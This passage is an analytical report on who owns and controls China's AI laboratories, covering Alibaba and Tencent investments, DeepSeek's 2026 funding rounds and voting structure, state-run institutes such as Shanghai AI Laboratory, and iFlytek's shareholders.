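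Extra money also may not solve these companies' main problem. In November 2025, Wu thought Alibaba's plan to invest 380 billion yuan over three years was a bit conservative, according to Yicai Global's *Alibaba’s Quarterly Profit Halves on Heavy AI Investment, Consumer Subsidies*. A year later he said that Alibaba might cut its long-term plans for data centres because of changes in computing policy around the world, and that new export controls made supplies uncertain. According to 饶, he expects Alibaba's own chips to help as production grows in 2027 and 2028. Alibaba had 474.5 billion yuan in cash and liquid investments in June 2026, so it seems to be short of chips more than money.

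State funds get a chance to invest in a laboratory when its parent company spins it off, as Kuaishou did with Kling. If Alibaba or Tencent wanted to list its laboratory separately, state-linked funds would probably be among the first to ask for shares.

### The parents as investors in start-ups

These companies also buy minority stakes in rival laboratories. Alibaba backed Moonshot and MiniMax, and Tencent backed MiniMax, StepFun and, in 2026, DeepSeek. Tencent's investment portfolio was worth about 903 billion yuan in June 2026, or 15 times the national AI fund, although most of it is outside AI.

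A technology company can pay for shares in a start-up partly with cloud credits, which let the start-up use the company's data centres free of charge up to a set amount. According to press reports in 2024, part of Alibaba's investment in Moonshot took this form. Suppose an investor gives a start-up 500 million yuan in cash and 500 million in credits, and supplying the credited computing power costs the investor 300 million. The investor gets shares priced at 1 billion yuan for 800 million. The start-up gets computing power it needs anyway, but it has to train its models on the investor's machines, and moving elsewhere later takes time and money.

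The investor can also bring customers. Tencent offers a range of models in WorkBuddy, which had more than 10 million daily users by November. A start-up whose model appears there reaches far more people than it could find alone, but then depends on a competitor for some of its sales.

The financial return can be large. Alibaba recorded 73.3 billion yuan of net interest and investment income in the third quarter of 2026, more than twice its operating profit, mainly because its shareholdings rose in value. These gains are largely unrealised, and Alibaba's holdings go well beyond AI start-ups. Still, a company that has to raise billions for data centres benefits from owning stakes it could sell.

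A stake can also make a later acquisition easier. The investor learns about the company's finances and staff before other bidders do, and its contract may let it match a rival offer. So far the leading start-ups have listed or kept raising money on their own rather than sell. A takeover by Alibaba or Tencent would also need approval from a competition regulator that has been wary of both since the regulatory campaign of 2020 to 2022.

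A large technology company can matter more to a start-up as an investor than a city government does. Alibaba's 36% stake in Moonshot in early 2024 was almost ten times the largest state-linked stake in Zhipu before Zhipu's listing. Investments by these companies also give their foreign shareholders an indirect interest in Chinese laboratories that may have no direct foreign shareholders. If Tencent owns 5% of a start-up, Prosus, which owns 22.6% of Tencent, indirectly holds about 1.1% of the start-up.

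### Are these laboratories beyond state ownership?

City funds are too small to invest in these laboratories, and the state has no known large stake in Alibaba, Tencent or ByteDance. Larger state investors can still buy shares, however. In 2012, China's sovereign wealth fund and an arm of the state-owned China Development Bank bought Alibaba shares to help the company buy back part of Yahoo's stake. State bodies also hold special management shares in some of these companies' Chinese subsidiaries.

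Price is the main obstacle to a larger state holding in Tencent. At HK$411, the lowest price Tencent paid for its own shares in June 2026, the company was worth about 3.2 trillion yuan. The national AI fund's entire capital would have bought 1.9% of it, and Prosus's stake would have cost about 12 times that capital. An investor that reaches 30% of a Hong Kong-listed company must normally offer to buy everyone else's shares, so Beijing could not openly build a controlling stake without being ready to pay for most of the company. The state banks could finance a purchase of that size, but that would require a major national decision.

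Beijing also gets some of what it wants from these companies without relying on shares. In May 2026 ByteDance raised its planned capital spending by at least a quarter and gave Chinese chips a larger share of the budget. According to *ByteDance raises 2026 capex by at least 25% amid AI boom* (Feng, 2026), it did so partly to limit geopolitical risk and partly to heed Beijing's call. How far such requests can go depends more on regulation and political pressure than on ownership.

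### What Beijing would have to take over

The cheapest option would be to take only the staff. A state laboratory could hire the Qwen team, or the government could ask Alibaba to lend it. But Alibaba would still own the model weights, code, data and chips. Researchers can also resign, and the best have plenty of other offers. Foreign shareholders would have little to claim compensation for, because a company does not own its staff, though losing the team would affect the share price.

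Taking over a subsidiary would give Beijing a working laboratory, but the parent would first have to create the subsidiary by moving contracts, intellectual property and computing power into a new company. A reporting division such as Alibaba's is not necessarily a separate legal entity, and Qwen's app depends on Alibaba's shopping and payment services. Separation would therefore be slow and would leave the new company relying on its old parent.

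Alibaba's shareholders might not get a vote on such a sale. Hong Kong's listing rules generally require one when a disposal reaches 25% of the company on any of several measures. The AI division brought in only 1.6% of Alibaba's revenue in the third quarter of 2026, although a high enough price could push the sale over the threshold on another measure. If the price was fair, shareholders would have no loss to sue over. If Alibaba sold too cheaply under pressure, they could try to sue its directors in the Cayman Islands for breaching their duty to the company, but damages from the directors would not reverse the sale.

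If the state took over a whole company, it would gain the data centres and the profits that pay for them, but also a large shopping or games business that an AI project does not need. It would also face the largest claims from foreign shareholders. China's Foreign Investment Law permits expropriation only in special circumstances and in the public interest, with fair and reasonable compensation. However, foreign shareholders in Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance own part of a Cayman company, which controls some of the Chinese businesses only by contract. If Beijing cancelled those contracts, the shareholders would keep their Cayman shares, but the shares would lose much of their value. It is unclear whether Chinese courts would treat these shareholders as owners entitled to compensation.

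Prosus is better placed than most shareholders to seek compensation for expropriation. It holds its Tencent shares through a Dutch company, and the Netherlands has an investment treaty with China that allows investors to take expropriation claims to international arbitration. Prosus would still have to persuade the arbitrators that the treaty covers a minority stake held through the Cayman Islands. The United States and China never concluded such a treaty, so American shareholders do not have this option. They could sue the companies over misleading statements, but the Chinese government would not pay any damages.

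## DeepSeek: from hedge-fund money to state-linked shareholders

DeepSeek had no outside shareholders until 2026, which made it an exception among Chinese AI start-ups. Liang Wenfeng founded it in Hangzhou in 2023. According to *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026), all its funding came from the balance sheet of High-Flyer, Liang's quantitative hedge fund, which uses computer models to trade shares. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia chips for its own research before the United States restricted such exports in 2022, so DeepSeek started with hardware that few start-ups could get. No city government owned shares in DeepSeek, and no investors could demand that it list its shares or return their money.

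### Why Liang took outside money

A hedge fund can support a research laboratory, but probably not one that competes with Alibaba on computing power. Suppose a fund manages 70 billion yuan, charges clients 1% a year and keeps a fifth of their gains. If it returns 20% in a year, it earns 0.7 billion yuan in fees and 2.8 billion from the gains, or 3.5 billion in total. Alibaba's AI division costs more than four times that in one quarter.

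DeepSeek dropped its policy of refusing outside capital so that it could pay for computing capacity and better employee benefits, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. The benefits may have mattered as much as the computing capacity. Zhipu and MiniMax had listed in January and could offer researchers shares with a market price, while DeepSeek's shares had no price until an outside investor bought some.

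### The June round

DeepSeek has never announced its first round, so most of the amounts come from unnamed sources. The Information reported a total of more than 50 billion yuan, citing two people with direct knowledge. *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) puts it at about 51 billion. Liang supplied about 20 billion of this himself, Tencent 10 billion and the battery maker CATL 5 billion. The other investors included the internet companies NetEase and JD.com, the venture firms Monolith and IDG Capital, and the national AI fund.

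The company register shows how the deal worked. 东方财富网's *DeepSeek首轮融资落地 腾讯、宁德时代、国家人工智能产业基金悉数入股* (2026) and 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, describe the main steps:

1. In mid-May a new partnership, Hangzhou Chengli, appeared in the register.
2. The outside investors put their money into this partnership. Tencent has just over a third of it, and CATL and a related fund about a sixth.
3. The partnership became a shareholder of DeepSeek, with 8.52%.
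4. A company called Hangzhou Chengce, of which Liang owns 99%, is the partnership's general partner and casts its votes.
5. The national AI fund stayed out of the partnership and bought 0.28% of DeepSeek directly.

The best evidence of the price comes from a luggage maker. Anhui Korrun had put 40 million yuan into a Monolith fund, and as a listed company it had to report what the fund bought. Its filing, as AsiaOne reported in July, gives 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek:

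2.9 billion ÷ 0.008265 = about 351 billion yuan for the whole company

Press estimates of DeepSeek's valuation ranged from about 330 billion to 400 billion yuan. The filing does not specify whether the fund bought new or existing shares, but the price it paid fits the leaked figures well. At a valuation of 351 billion yuan, the partnership's 8.52% stake cost about 30 billion. Adding Liang's 20 billion and the national AI fund's reported 980 million gives about 51 billion. Liang's own money seems to have gone into DeepSeek separately, since the partnership is only large enough for the outsiders' 30 billion.

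It is unclear where Liang found 20 billion yuan in cash. Hurun's rich list put his wealth at 280 billion yuan in October, but that is roughly what his DeepSeek shares alone were worth at the June price. High-Flyer's past profits are the most likely source.

The investors in the partnership also gave up their votes and agreed to keep their shares for five years unless DeepSeek listed earlier, according to The Information's sources. The loss of votes is easy to believe, because investors in a partnership run by Liang's company would have no votes anyway. There is no public record of the five-year lock-up.

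Before the deal closed, people in the market expected the state's chip fund, the Big Fund, to lead the round. Jiang (2026), in *How DeepSeek's landmark funding cements founder's grip amid heated AI rivalry*, reports that Liang became the largest backer instead. One of Jiang's sources said Liang told investors at an online meeting in May that DeepSeek wanted to make its models more intelligent and had no interest in anything else. State-linked investors supplied about 2% of the round.

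### The October round

DeepSeek began raising money again in mid-July, a month after the first round closed. It sought 50 billion yuan and raised about 105.5 billion. Yicai Global attributes the increase to overwhelming investor demand. 智东西, summarising a report by The Information, gives two other reasons. The price in China of a server with eight Nvidia B300 chips rose from about 15 million yuan to 19 million in four months, and DeepSeek wanted reserves in case the AI boom ended.

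The chip price explains only part of the increase. Servers that cost 50 billion yuan in July would have cost DeepSeek about 63 billion in October. The other 42 billion must have had another purpose, and a company that expects its costs to keep rising has good reason to take money when investors offer it.

This time 31 investing entities entered through a second partnership, Hangzhou Chengyan, which now owns 17.27% of DeepSeek. Liang's company Chengce also manages this partnership. Before the investors joined, Chengce held 5,000 yuan of the partnership's 6,000 yuan in registered capital, or 83.33%. Its share has since fallen to 0.0001%. If Chengce has added no capital, Liang controls the votes on the partnership's DeepSeek stake through a contribution of 5,000 yuan.

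State-linked investors supplied about 27% of the money, according to The Information's figures. Investment companies belonging to China Mobile and Citic Securities, a large brokerage, each hold 7.65% of the partnership, and China Telecom holds 2.87%. Tencent and CATL are the largest investors, with about 9.57% each.

### How far the records support the leaks

The registry lists DeepSeek's owners and their stakes, but not what they paid. The October partnership's registered capital is 3.4 billion yuan, a small fraction of the reported investment.

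| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek's five direct shareholders and their percentages | Company register |
| The 31 investors and each one's share of the October partnership | Company register |
| Liang's company manages both partnerships | Company register |
| Price of about 351 billion yuan in June | Calculated from a listed company's filing |
| Rounds of 51 billion and 105.5 billion yuan | Unnamed sources |
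| No votes for investors in the partnerships | Press reports, consistent with the register |
| Five-year lock-up in the June round | Unnamed sources |

The register nevertheless supports the leaked amounts. On 30 October, The Information reported that Tencent had invested 10 billion yuan in the second round, Monolith 7.5 billion and the investment firm Boyu 3.5 billion. When DeepSeek updated the register in November, these investors' shares of the partnership were 9.57%, 7.17% and 3.35%. These are in the same proportions as the reported amounts, so the sources had evidently seen the real list. The register alone would not reveal an error that inflated every amount by the same percentage, but such an error seems unlikely.

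The reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan looks slightly high. The new shares make up 17.43% of the company, including those that the national AI fund bought directly:

105.5 billion ÷ 0.1743 = about 605 billion yuan

This also matches a valuation of 500 billion before the round plus 105.5 billion of new money. Reuters had reported in July that DeepSeek was aiming for a valuation of about 500 billion. The price per share rose about 42% between the two rounds, so most of the state-linked investors paid considerably more per share than Tencent and CATL had in June.

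### Who casts the votes

川观新闻's *梁文锋股权被稀释！深度求索工商变更落地，DeepSeek前五大股东曝光* (2026) lists the five direct shareholders that together own all of DeepSeek after the registry change of 17 November. The July percentages in the table are the same holdings divided by the smaller number of shares that existed then.

| Direct shareholder | July 2026 | 17 November 2026 | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ningbo Cheng'en, an older partnership | 60.19% | 49.70% | Apparently Liang |
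| Liang Wenfeng | 31.01% | 25.60% | Liang |
| October partnership (Chengyan) | None | 17.27% | Liang's company |
| June partnership (Chengli) | 8.52% | 7.04% | Liang's company |
| National AI fund | 0.28% | 0.39% | The fund's manager |

Liang's economic stake, direct and indirect, is about 67.42%, according to IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026). That figure implies that he owns about 84% of Ningbo Cheng'en. If he controls its votes, which is very likely, he casts 99.6% of all votes in DeepSeek. The national AI fund casts the remaining 0.4%.

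Liang has sold about a quarter of DeepSeek to outsiders but has given up almost none of the votes. By comparison, Zhipu's founders held about 30% of Zhipu's votes in July.

### The national AI fund's 0.28%

The national AI fund bought again in November and now holds a 0.3925% stake, according to the registry. Many reports still give its July stake of 0.28%, which predates the second round.

Registered capital makes it possible to separate the two purchases. DeepSeek's total rose from 16.447 million yuan to 19.919 million. The fund's 0.3925% of the new total is about 78,200 yuan, of which it acquired 32,200 in the second round. It therefore held about 46,000 yuan before:

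46,000 ÷ 16.447 million = 0.28%

If the fund had not bought more, the new shares would have diluted this stake:

46,000 ÷ 19.919 million = 0.23%

In its second purchase, the fund took more than three times the roughly 9,700 yuan of new registered capital it needed to keep its stake at 0.28%, which shows that it wanted a larger stake, though still a very small one. It reportedly paid about 1 billion yuan in each round, so its total investment in DeepSeek is close to 2 billion yuan, or 3% of the fund's capital.

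### Adding up the state-linked share

China Mobile has 7.65% of a partnership that owns 17.27% of DeepSeek, so its look-through share is:

0.0765 × 0.1727 = 0.0132, or 1.3%

The table repeats this calculation for the other identifiable state-linked investors. The partnership shares come from *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (杨, 2026), which lists every investor in the October partnership.

| Investor | Share of October partnership | Look-through share of DeepSeek |
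|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Citic Securities | 7.65% | 1.32% |
| Fund linked to the insurer China Life | 4.78% | 0.83% |
| China Telecom | 2.87% | 0.50% |
| National AI fund | Invests directly | 0.39% |
| Fund linked to the chip maker SMIC | 1.60% | 0.28% |
| Fund of the investment bank CICC and a Hebei steel group | 1.43% | 0.25% |
| CICC | 0.48% | 0.08% |
| **Total** | **About 26.5%** | **About 5.0%** |

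These investors supplied about 27% of the October money, counting the national AI fund's direct purchase. The Information reported the same figure, so it probably counted the same investors as state-linked.

Two of the entries are borderline. The state conglomerate Citic is Citic Securities' largest shareholder but owns only about a fifth of it, and SMIC has several large state shareholders, none of which holds a majority. Without these two, the total falls to about 3.4%.

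The total could also be higher than 5%, because state money can enter through private funds. 上海证券报's *出资超95亿元！至少9家券商参投DeepSeek* (2026) found nine brokerages among the direct and indirect investors. The Citic Securities and CICC groups invested through their own companies. The seven brokerages outside those groups, most of which have local or central government owners, together hold only about 0.15% of DeepSeek, and part of that is inside the SMIC-linked fund in the table.

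A larger amount could come from city funds, state insurers or the social security fund, which often invest with private managers. Venture and private-equity firms own about 8% of DeepSeek through the two partnerships. If a quarter of their money came from state-linked investors, the state's share would rise by about 2 percentage points. That fraction is a guess, because several of these funds have not published full lists of partners.

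The state-linked share of DeepSeek in November 2026 is probably between 3.4% and 7%, with 5% as the best estimate. After the June round, the only identified state-linked shareholder was the national AI fund, with 0.28%. Tencent owns about 4% from its investments in both rounds.

The look-through figures also overstate some investors' own exposure. The CICC and steel group fund holds 1.43% of the October partnership, but CICC's own money accounts for only 0.0045 percentage points of that, and the fund's other partners supplied the rest. The table counts the fund as state-linked because of who runs it. This classification makes little practical difference here, since neither CICC nor the steel group gets a vote in DeepSeek.

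### What the state got for its money

State-linked investors put nearly 30 billion yuan into DeepSeek over the two rounds, almost all of it in October. This could mean that the state bought a foothold in the country's most prominent AI laboratory, or that Liang took its money and conceded almost nothing in return.

The second reading fits what is known about control much better. Between June and October, state-linked investors' money in DeepSeek grew about thirtyfold, but their share of the votes rose only from 0.28% to 0.39%. China Mobile invested roughly 8 billion yuan and received no votes. According to 杨's sources, DeepSeek vetted the investors behind each fund and rejected one whom several fund managers wanted to bring in. The sources also say that investors who asked for better terms generally found them non-negotiable and received little information about the company.

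According to 杨, one state investor stayed out of the October round because its rules did not allow it to invest through such a structure. DeepSeek still raised twice its original target, so its founder had little reason to offer the state special rights, although he may have had political reasons that a term sheet would not show.

The exception Liang made for the national AI fund is the best evidence for the foothold reading. The fund is the only outside investor with shares in DeepSeek itself, and it kept that status in the second round. Its 0.39% stake is too small to decide a vote, but DeepSeek is a limited liability company, and China's Company Law lets any shareholder in such a company read the minutes of shareholders' and board meetings and ask to inspect the accounts. In a joint-stock company like Zhipu, only shareholders with at least 3% of the shares can ask to inspect the accounts.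 The national AI fund may therefore have a legal right to see more of DeepSeek's affairs than Tencent, which has invested ten times as much.

The fund may also have negotiated rights that the register does not show, such as the redemption rights it received at Kling, but no report mentions a board seat or a veto at DeepSeek.

Another possible explanation for the exception is that the national AI fund's rules required it. The state investor that stayed out in October could not accept a structure of this kind, and the national AI fund may have had a similar rule but enough standing to negotiate a direct stake instead. If so, the direct stake met a legal requirement, and Liang gave up very little by allowing it. Nobody involved has publicly explained the arrangement, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

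The other state-linked investors had commercial reasons to take part. Brokerages have been making large profits from shares in technology companies. Citic Securities' investment subsidiary earned 1.975 billion yuan in the first half of 2026, according to 上海证券报, and its investment of roughly 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek is about four times that. Citic Securities is also reportedly preparing DeepSeek's stock-market listing, so it stands to earn fees as well as any gain on the shares. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud services to businesses and could offer DeepSeek's models to their customers.

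杨 reports that a large share of the investors had a policy motive: they joined partly to support Chinese AI models. Private investors can share this motive, and investors who support a company do not necessarily direct it.

There is no evidence from the two rounds that state investors acquired control of DeepSeek, or even a blocking minority. State-linked investors could still influence the company without votes, for instance if China Mobile became one of its largest customers. Beijing also has means of pressure that do not depend on shares, such as the reported restrictions on DeepSeek's staff travel and chip choices.

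### What a listing would change

DeepSeek is preparing to list on Shanghai's STAR Market. It hired a former partner at the investment firm Hillhouse as its finance chief in September, and 刘 reports market talk that it will file by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. The prospectus should settle several of the open questions, including who controls Ningbo Cheng'en and whether the national AI fund has special rights.

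A listing could also give the state-linked investors votes for the first time. The five-year lock-up would reportedly end when DeepSeek lists, though Chinese law would normally bar existing shareholders from selling for at least a year after that. The partnerships could later sell their shares and pay out the money, or hand the shares to their investors. If they handed over the shares, China Mobile would hold its 1.3% directly and could vote it.

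Liang would still be in control. Even if both partnerships gave away all their shares, he and Ningbo Cheng'en would keep 75.3% of DeepSeek. Suppose the company also sold new shares amounting to 10% of its enlarged capital:

75.3% × 0.9 = 67.8%

This is just above the two thirds needed to change the company's charter or approve a merger. The identified state-linked investors would together hold about 4.5%, unless they bought more shares on the market.

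## Laboratories the state runs itself

A state-run laboratory here means either a research institute that a government founded and mainly funds or a model team inside a state-owned company. China Mobile has such a team. It can direct those researchers because it pays their salaries and owns their computers, whereas its investment of about 8 billion yuan in DeepSeek gave it no votes.

| Laboratory | Founder | Who appoints the head | Main models |
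|---|---|---|---|
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | Shanghai city government, 2020 | The city | InternLM, Intern-S |
| Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence | Beijing city government and the science ministry, 2018 | Its governing council | Wu Dao, Emu |
| Peng Cheng Laboratory, Shenzhen | Guangdong province and Shenzhen, 2018 | The founding governments | PanGu-α (with Huawei), Mind |
| Institute of Automation, Beijing | Chinese Academy of Sciences | The academy's leadership | Zidong Taichu |
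| China Telecom's AI institute | China Telecom | The company | TeleChat |
| China Mobile's AI institute | China Mobile | The company | Jiutian |

The table's entries for Shanghai and Shenzhen are based on the assumption that whoever founded each institute chooses its head. At the two telecoms companies, the Communist Party's personnel department picks the top executives, who pick the head of the model team.

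### Shanghai AI Laboratory

The Shanghai laboratory is the strongest of the public institutes in language models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, spent 14 years at IBM, ran AI research at the online retailer JD.com and founded a start-up, according to LabIndex's *Zhou Bowen (周伯文)*. He took over in 2024 after the death of the founding director, Tang Xiao'ou, who also co-founded the AI company SenseTime. Zhou is still a tenured professor at Tsinghua.

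*Profile*, by the Berlin China-research institute MERICS, classes the laboratory as a "New R&D Institute". Governments created this type of institute to avoid the fixed posts and pay scales of older state research bodies, which lets a city hire someone with Zhou's career. *Profile* also describes the laboratory's leading role in China's technical standards for language models and its large programme of safety research, which includes testing whether models resist attacks or help with weapons of mass destruction.

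LabIndex's *PJLab* estimates the laboratory's annual budget at 5 to 8 billion yuan and its computing cluster at more than 30,000 AI chips, but this unofficial index gives no source for either number. Even the top of that budget range is about what Alibaba's AI division spends in seven weeks.

In February 2026 the laboratory released Intern-S1-Pro, a science model with a trillion parameters, which it called the largest open science model in the world. It is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning that only part of the network works on any given piece of text. According to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Shanghai AI Lab open-sources trillion-parameter science AI model* (2026), it uses eight of its 512 "experts" at a time, or about 22 billion parameters.

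The same laboratory soon followed with a much smaller model, Intern-S2-Preview. Its 35-billion-parameter version performs comparably to Intern-S1-Pro on several core scientific tasks with about a thirtieth of the parameters, according to the model's public description, InternLM's *Intern-S2-Preview*. But the laboratory built it by continuing to train Qwen3.5, which Alibaba had published for anyone to use, on scientific material, rather than training a model from scratch.

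The laboratory's latest model, from August 2026, has 397 billion parameters. That is also the size of the largest open Qwen3.5 model, and the two share an uncommon design component, so this one probably started from Alibaba's work as well. *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026), its technical report, explains what the laboratory added:

1. It trained the model on scientific documents as page images as well as text, so that the model could learn from figures, tables and equations.
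2. It fine-tuned the model on worked solutions, which it generated with Intern-S1-Pro and "other leading open-source models".
3. It trained two specialist versions by reinforcement learning (rewarding successful answers), one for reasoning and one for long tasks with software tools.
4. It merged the two specialists into a single model.

The researchers also built an add-on memory for biology, which raised the score on a biology test from 56.92 to 60.32 without changing the main model. Another module forecasts numerical series such as scientific measurements. This is serious research, and it makes sense to start from an open model because repeating Alibaba's basic training would cost a great deal and teach a science laboratory little. The Shanghai team knows how to train its own models, as it did with the earlier InternLM series, but its best recent work depends on Alibaba, a private company,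 continuing to give models away.

### Beijing, Shenzhen and the Academy of Sciences

The Beijing academy was once ahead of the private sector. In June 2021 it announced Wu Dao 2.0, a model with 1.75 trillion parameters, before any of today's leading start-ups except Zhipu had become significant. Zhipu's founder, Tang Jie, led the project. The academy has since moved towards robotics, models that handle images and video, and software that lets AI programs run on different makers' chips. The United States added the academy to its Entity List in March 2025. Zhipu is also on the list.

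Peng Cheng Laboratory is best known for its computers. In 2021 it and Huawei trained PanGu-α, a language model with up to 200 billion parameters, on 2,048 of Huawei's Ascend chips. This was an early demonstration that a large model could be trained without Nvidia chips. The laboratory also worked with Baidu that year on a version of Baidu's Ernie model. In both cases a private company supplied much of the model expertise and the state laboratory much of the computing power.

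The Chinese Academy of Sciences runs more than a hundred institutes. Its Institute of Automation developed Zidong Taichu, a family of models for text, images and sound, on Huawei's chips. Its Institute of Computing Technology has contributed to AI mainly through its spinoff companies, above all the chip designer Cambricon.

### Model teams in the telecoms companies

Li Xuelong, China Telecom's chief scientist, leads the company's AI institute. *Training Report of TeleChat3-MoE* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes the institute's latest large family of models, which runs from about 105 billion parameters to more than a trillion and uses Ascend chips throughout. Of the report's 54 authors, 17 belong to a second organisation, apparently Huawei.

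The report is mostly about training one model on thousands of Chinese chips without breakdowns or idle time. That work is useful to a government worried about export controls, but the report doesn't establish how good the model is.

China Mobile's Jiutian models play a similar role, serving its call centres, its network engineers, and the government offices and state companies that buy its cloud services. A telecoms company can make money from these customers with an adequate model, and it can offer DeepSeek or Qwen to those who want a better one. It therefore has less reason than Moonshot to spend everything it has on building a frontier model.

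### Where the people go

Many founders of private developers came from state institutes. Besides Tang Jie, Yang Zhilin worked on Wu Dao before he started Moonshot, and some of the Tsinghua researchers behind ModelBest also worked on Wu Dao. The Institute of Automation produced Wenge (中科闻歌), a language-model company that listed in Hong Kong in June 2026, according to 战投观察's list of the China Internet Investment Fund's holdings.

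The institutes also share tools. The Shanghai laboratory publishes the software it uses to train and run its models, and OpenCompass, a widely used set of tests. In March 2026 it and its partners launched a platform for allocating computing power to researchers and a database of scientific material for training, according to GMT8 Press' *Shanghai launches super-intelligent integration computing power platform and scientific intelligence database* (2026). Start-ups can use much of this without giving the state an ownership stake.

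Money is the obvious reason for leaving. An employee with 0.01% of Zhipu held shares worth HK$100 million on the day in June when the company's market value passed HK$1 trillion. A public institute can pay a good salary, and a professor can often keep a university chair, but young engineers cannot get rich there because it has no shares to give them.

Computing power and purpose probably matter too. Someone who wants to train the best general model in China will get more chips at Alibaba or DeepSeek than at an institute that divides its cluster among biology, weather and robotics. The evidence is mostly individual careers, though, and some people move from companies to state laboratories. Zhou came from business, as did Wang Zhongyuan, who worked at Kuaishou before becoming president of the Beijing academy in 2024.

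### iFlytek, the borderline case

iFlytek makes speech software, learning tablets and the Spark language models. It grew out of the University of Science and Technology of China in Hefei, where its founder and chairman, Liu Qingfeng, took his doctorate. It also hosts a national key laboratory, so there is a state research programme inside a listed company. People sometimes describe iFlytek as state-owned because its largest shareholder is China Mobile, which first invested in 2013.

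The table shows the main holdings relevant to control on 30 June 2026. The stakes come from iFlytek's (2026) half-year report, *2026年半年度报告摘要*.

| Shareholder | Stake | Who casts the votes |
|---|---|---|
| China Mobile | 9.65% | China Mobile |
| Liu Qingfeng | 5.34% | Liu |
| Anhui Yanzhi, a company Liu controls | 2.67% | Liu |
| The university's asset company | 2.16% | The university |
| Wang Renhua, a colleague of Liu's | 0.86% | Liu |
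| National AI fund | 0.80% | The fund's manager |
| Wu Xiaoru, a colleague of Liu's | 0.76% | Liu |

According to iFlytek's annual report for 2025, *2025年年度报告*, Wang and Wu are two of 14 colleagues who signed their votes over to Liu in 2016 and 2019 for as long as they hold the shares. Their votes bring Liu's total to 9.63%, about 540,000 shares fewer than China Mobile's. He is ahead if the other 12 colleagues together hold just 0.02% of the company. Two of those 12 are still directors, so he is almost certainly ahead already.

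The three state-linked shareholders in the table together hold 12.6%, probably more than Liu can gather. A second state fund, for technology with both military and civilian uses, also bought shares in April 2026, but too few to rank among the ten largest holders. If these bodies voted as a bloc, they could outvote Liu whenever other shareholders did not vote. iFlytek has no record of any agreement among them to do so.

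iFlytek's annual report states that no single shareholder's stake is large enough to control the company, and names Liu as the "actual controller", the legal term for whoever directs a company in practice. It classes China Mobile as an investor with "significant influence", an accounting category for a shareholder that takes part in decisions without controlling them. The board fits this description. In April, five directors recused themselves from a vote on deals with China Mobile and other related companies, according to iFlytek's notice on those deals, *关于2026年度日常关联交易预计的公告*. Three of the five were Liu and two of the colleagues who gave him their votes, so at most two of the 11 directors can have been China Mobile's.

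iFlytek is thus private and state-invested, but Liu's control is much weaker than Liang Wenfeng's at DeepSeek. It would also be cheap to overturn. In July iFlytek set a maximum price of 62.13 yuan for buying back its own shares, which it described as 150% of the recent average, in a board notice, *第七届董事会第五次会议决议公告* (2026). The average was therefore about 41.4 yuan, and the company was worth:

41.4 × 2.402 billion shares = about 99 billion yuan

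At that price, the 8 billion yuan that China Mobile spent on DeepSeek would have raised its stake in iFlytek to nearly 18%. Instead, it stayed out of iFlytek's April share sale and let its stake slip from 10.03%. The national AI fund bought 19.17 million shares in the sale at 44.33 yuan each, for a total of 850 million yuan. That purchase also confirms the 0.80% holding in 战投观察's tally. Liu's company put in 300 million yuan. State investors evidently wanted iFlytek to have more money and were content to leave Liu in charge.

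State-owned companies also have influence as customers. China Mobile bought 1.13 billion yuan of goods and services from iFlytek in 2025, about 4% of iFlytek's revenue. Most of the 20 large Spark customers listed in iFlytek's annual report summary, *2025年年度报告摘要*, are state-owned, including six energy groups, several banks and China Mobile.

In the same document, iFlytek calls Spark the only mainstream general model in China trained entirely on Chinese computing power. It defines "mainstream" by app downloads or share of tenders; without that qualifier, TeleChat would be an obvious rival. iFlytek also says its November 2025 model reaches more than 95% of the overall performance of OpenAI's GPT-5, but doesn't explain the calculation. The company spent just over 3 billion yuan on research across all its products in the first half of 2026, about a fifth of what Alibaba's AI division costs in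 one quarter.

### How far behind

Around the end of 2024, MERICS described state-backed laboratories such as Shanghai's as "frontrunners in advanced AI development". That was fair for the Wu Dao years and may still hold for some scientific uses, but it is no longer true of general-purpose models.

The 35-billion-parameter Intern-S2-Preview scores 64% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, according to InternLM. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and Zhipu's GLM-5, both from early 2026, scored about 77%, according to their developers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, Intern-S2-Preview scores about 22% and the other two about 30%. The two private companies' models are many times larger, so the comparison exaggerates the difference in skill between the teams, though not the difference in what users can get from the models.

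Private developers have also made progress. According to GMT8 Press' *Intelligent Chart* (2026), Zhipu announced in June that GLM-5.2 had the best result of any available model on CodeArena, where users compare programming results without knowing which model produced them. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, seven times as many as Shanghai's August model, according to an article on Fudan University's website. The Shanghai laboratory's *Intern-S2-Preview* reports leading scores for its model on some scientific tests, but only "competitive" scores among open models on general tasks.

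The use of Qwen gives a rough measure of how far the state-run laboratories lag. Alibaba released Qwen3.5 in February 2026, and the Shanghai laboratory published its 397-billion-parameter model in August. If that model was built on Qwen3.5, its base was already six months old. Alibaba had moved to Qwen4 by November. Six months is therefore a reasonable minimum for the gap in general ability between the best state-run laboratory and the Chinese frontier. The gap for the telecoms teams is harder to measure and probably wider.

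The state does not lack money for its own laboratories. China Mobile alone planned about 151 billion yuan of capital spending for 2025, a quarter of it on computing power. The government could give one of its laboratories far more chips, but it would still have to persuade the people now at DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot to work there.

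## How Beijing can direct a company it does not own

Liang Wenfeng appears to control almost all the votes in DeepSeek, and the national AI fund has less than half a per cent. Many people who study Chinese business would consider those figures irrelevant. They argue that every large Chinese company depends on official favour, and that the Communist Party and the government have tools to influence a company whoever owns it, which would mean that Beijing can direct any laboratory.

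*Beyond Ownership*, by the legal scholars Milhaupt and Zheng (2015), is the best-known academic source for this view. It argues that the Chinese state has less control over state-owned companies, and more over private ones, than its shareholdings suggest. In 2010, for example, the agency that supervises central state-owned companies ordered 78 of them to leave the property business. Fewer than a quarter had done so by the end of 2012, and many had expanded.

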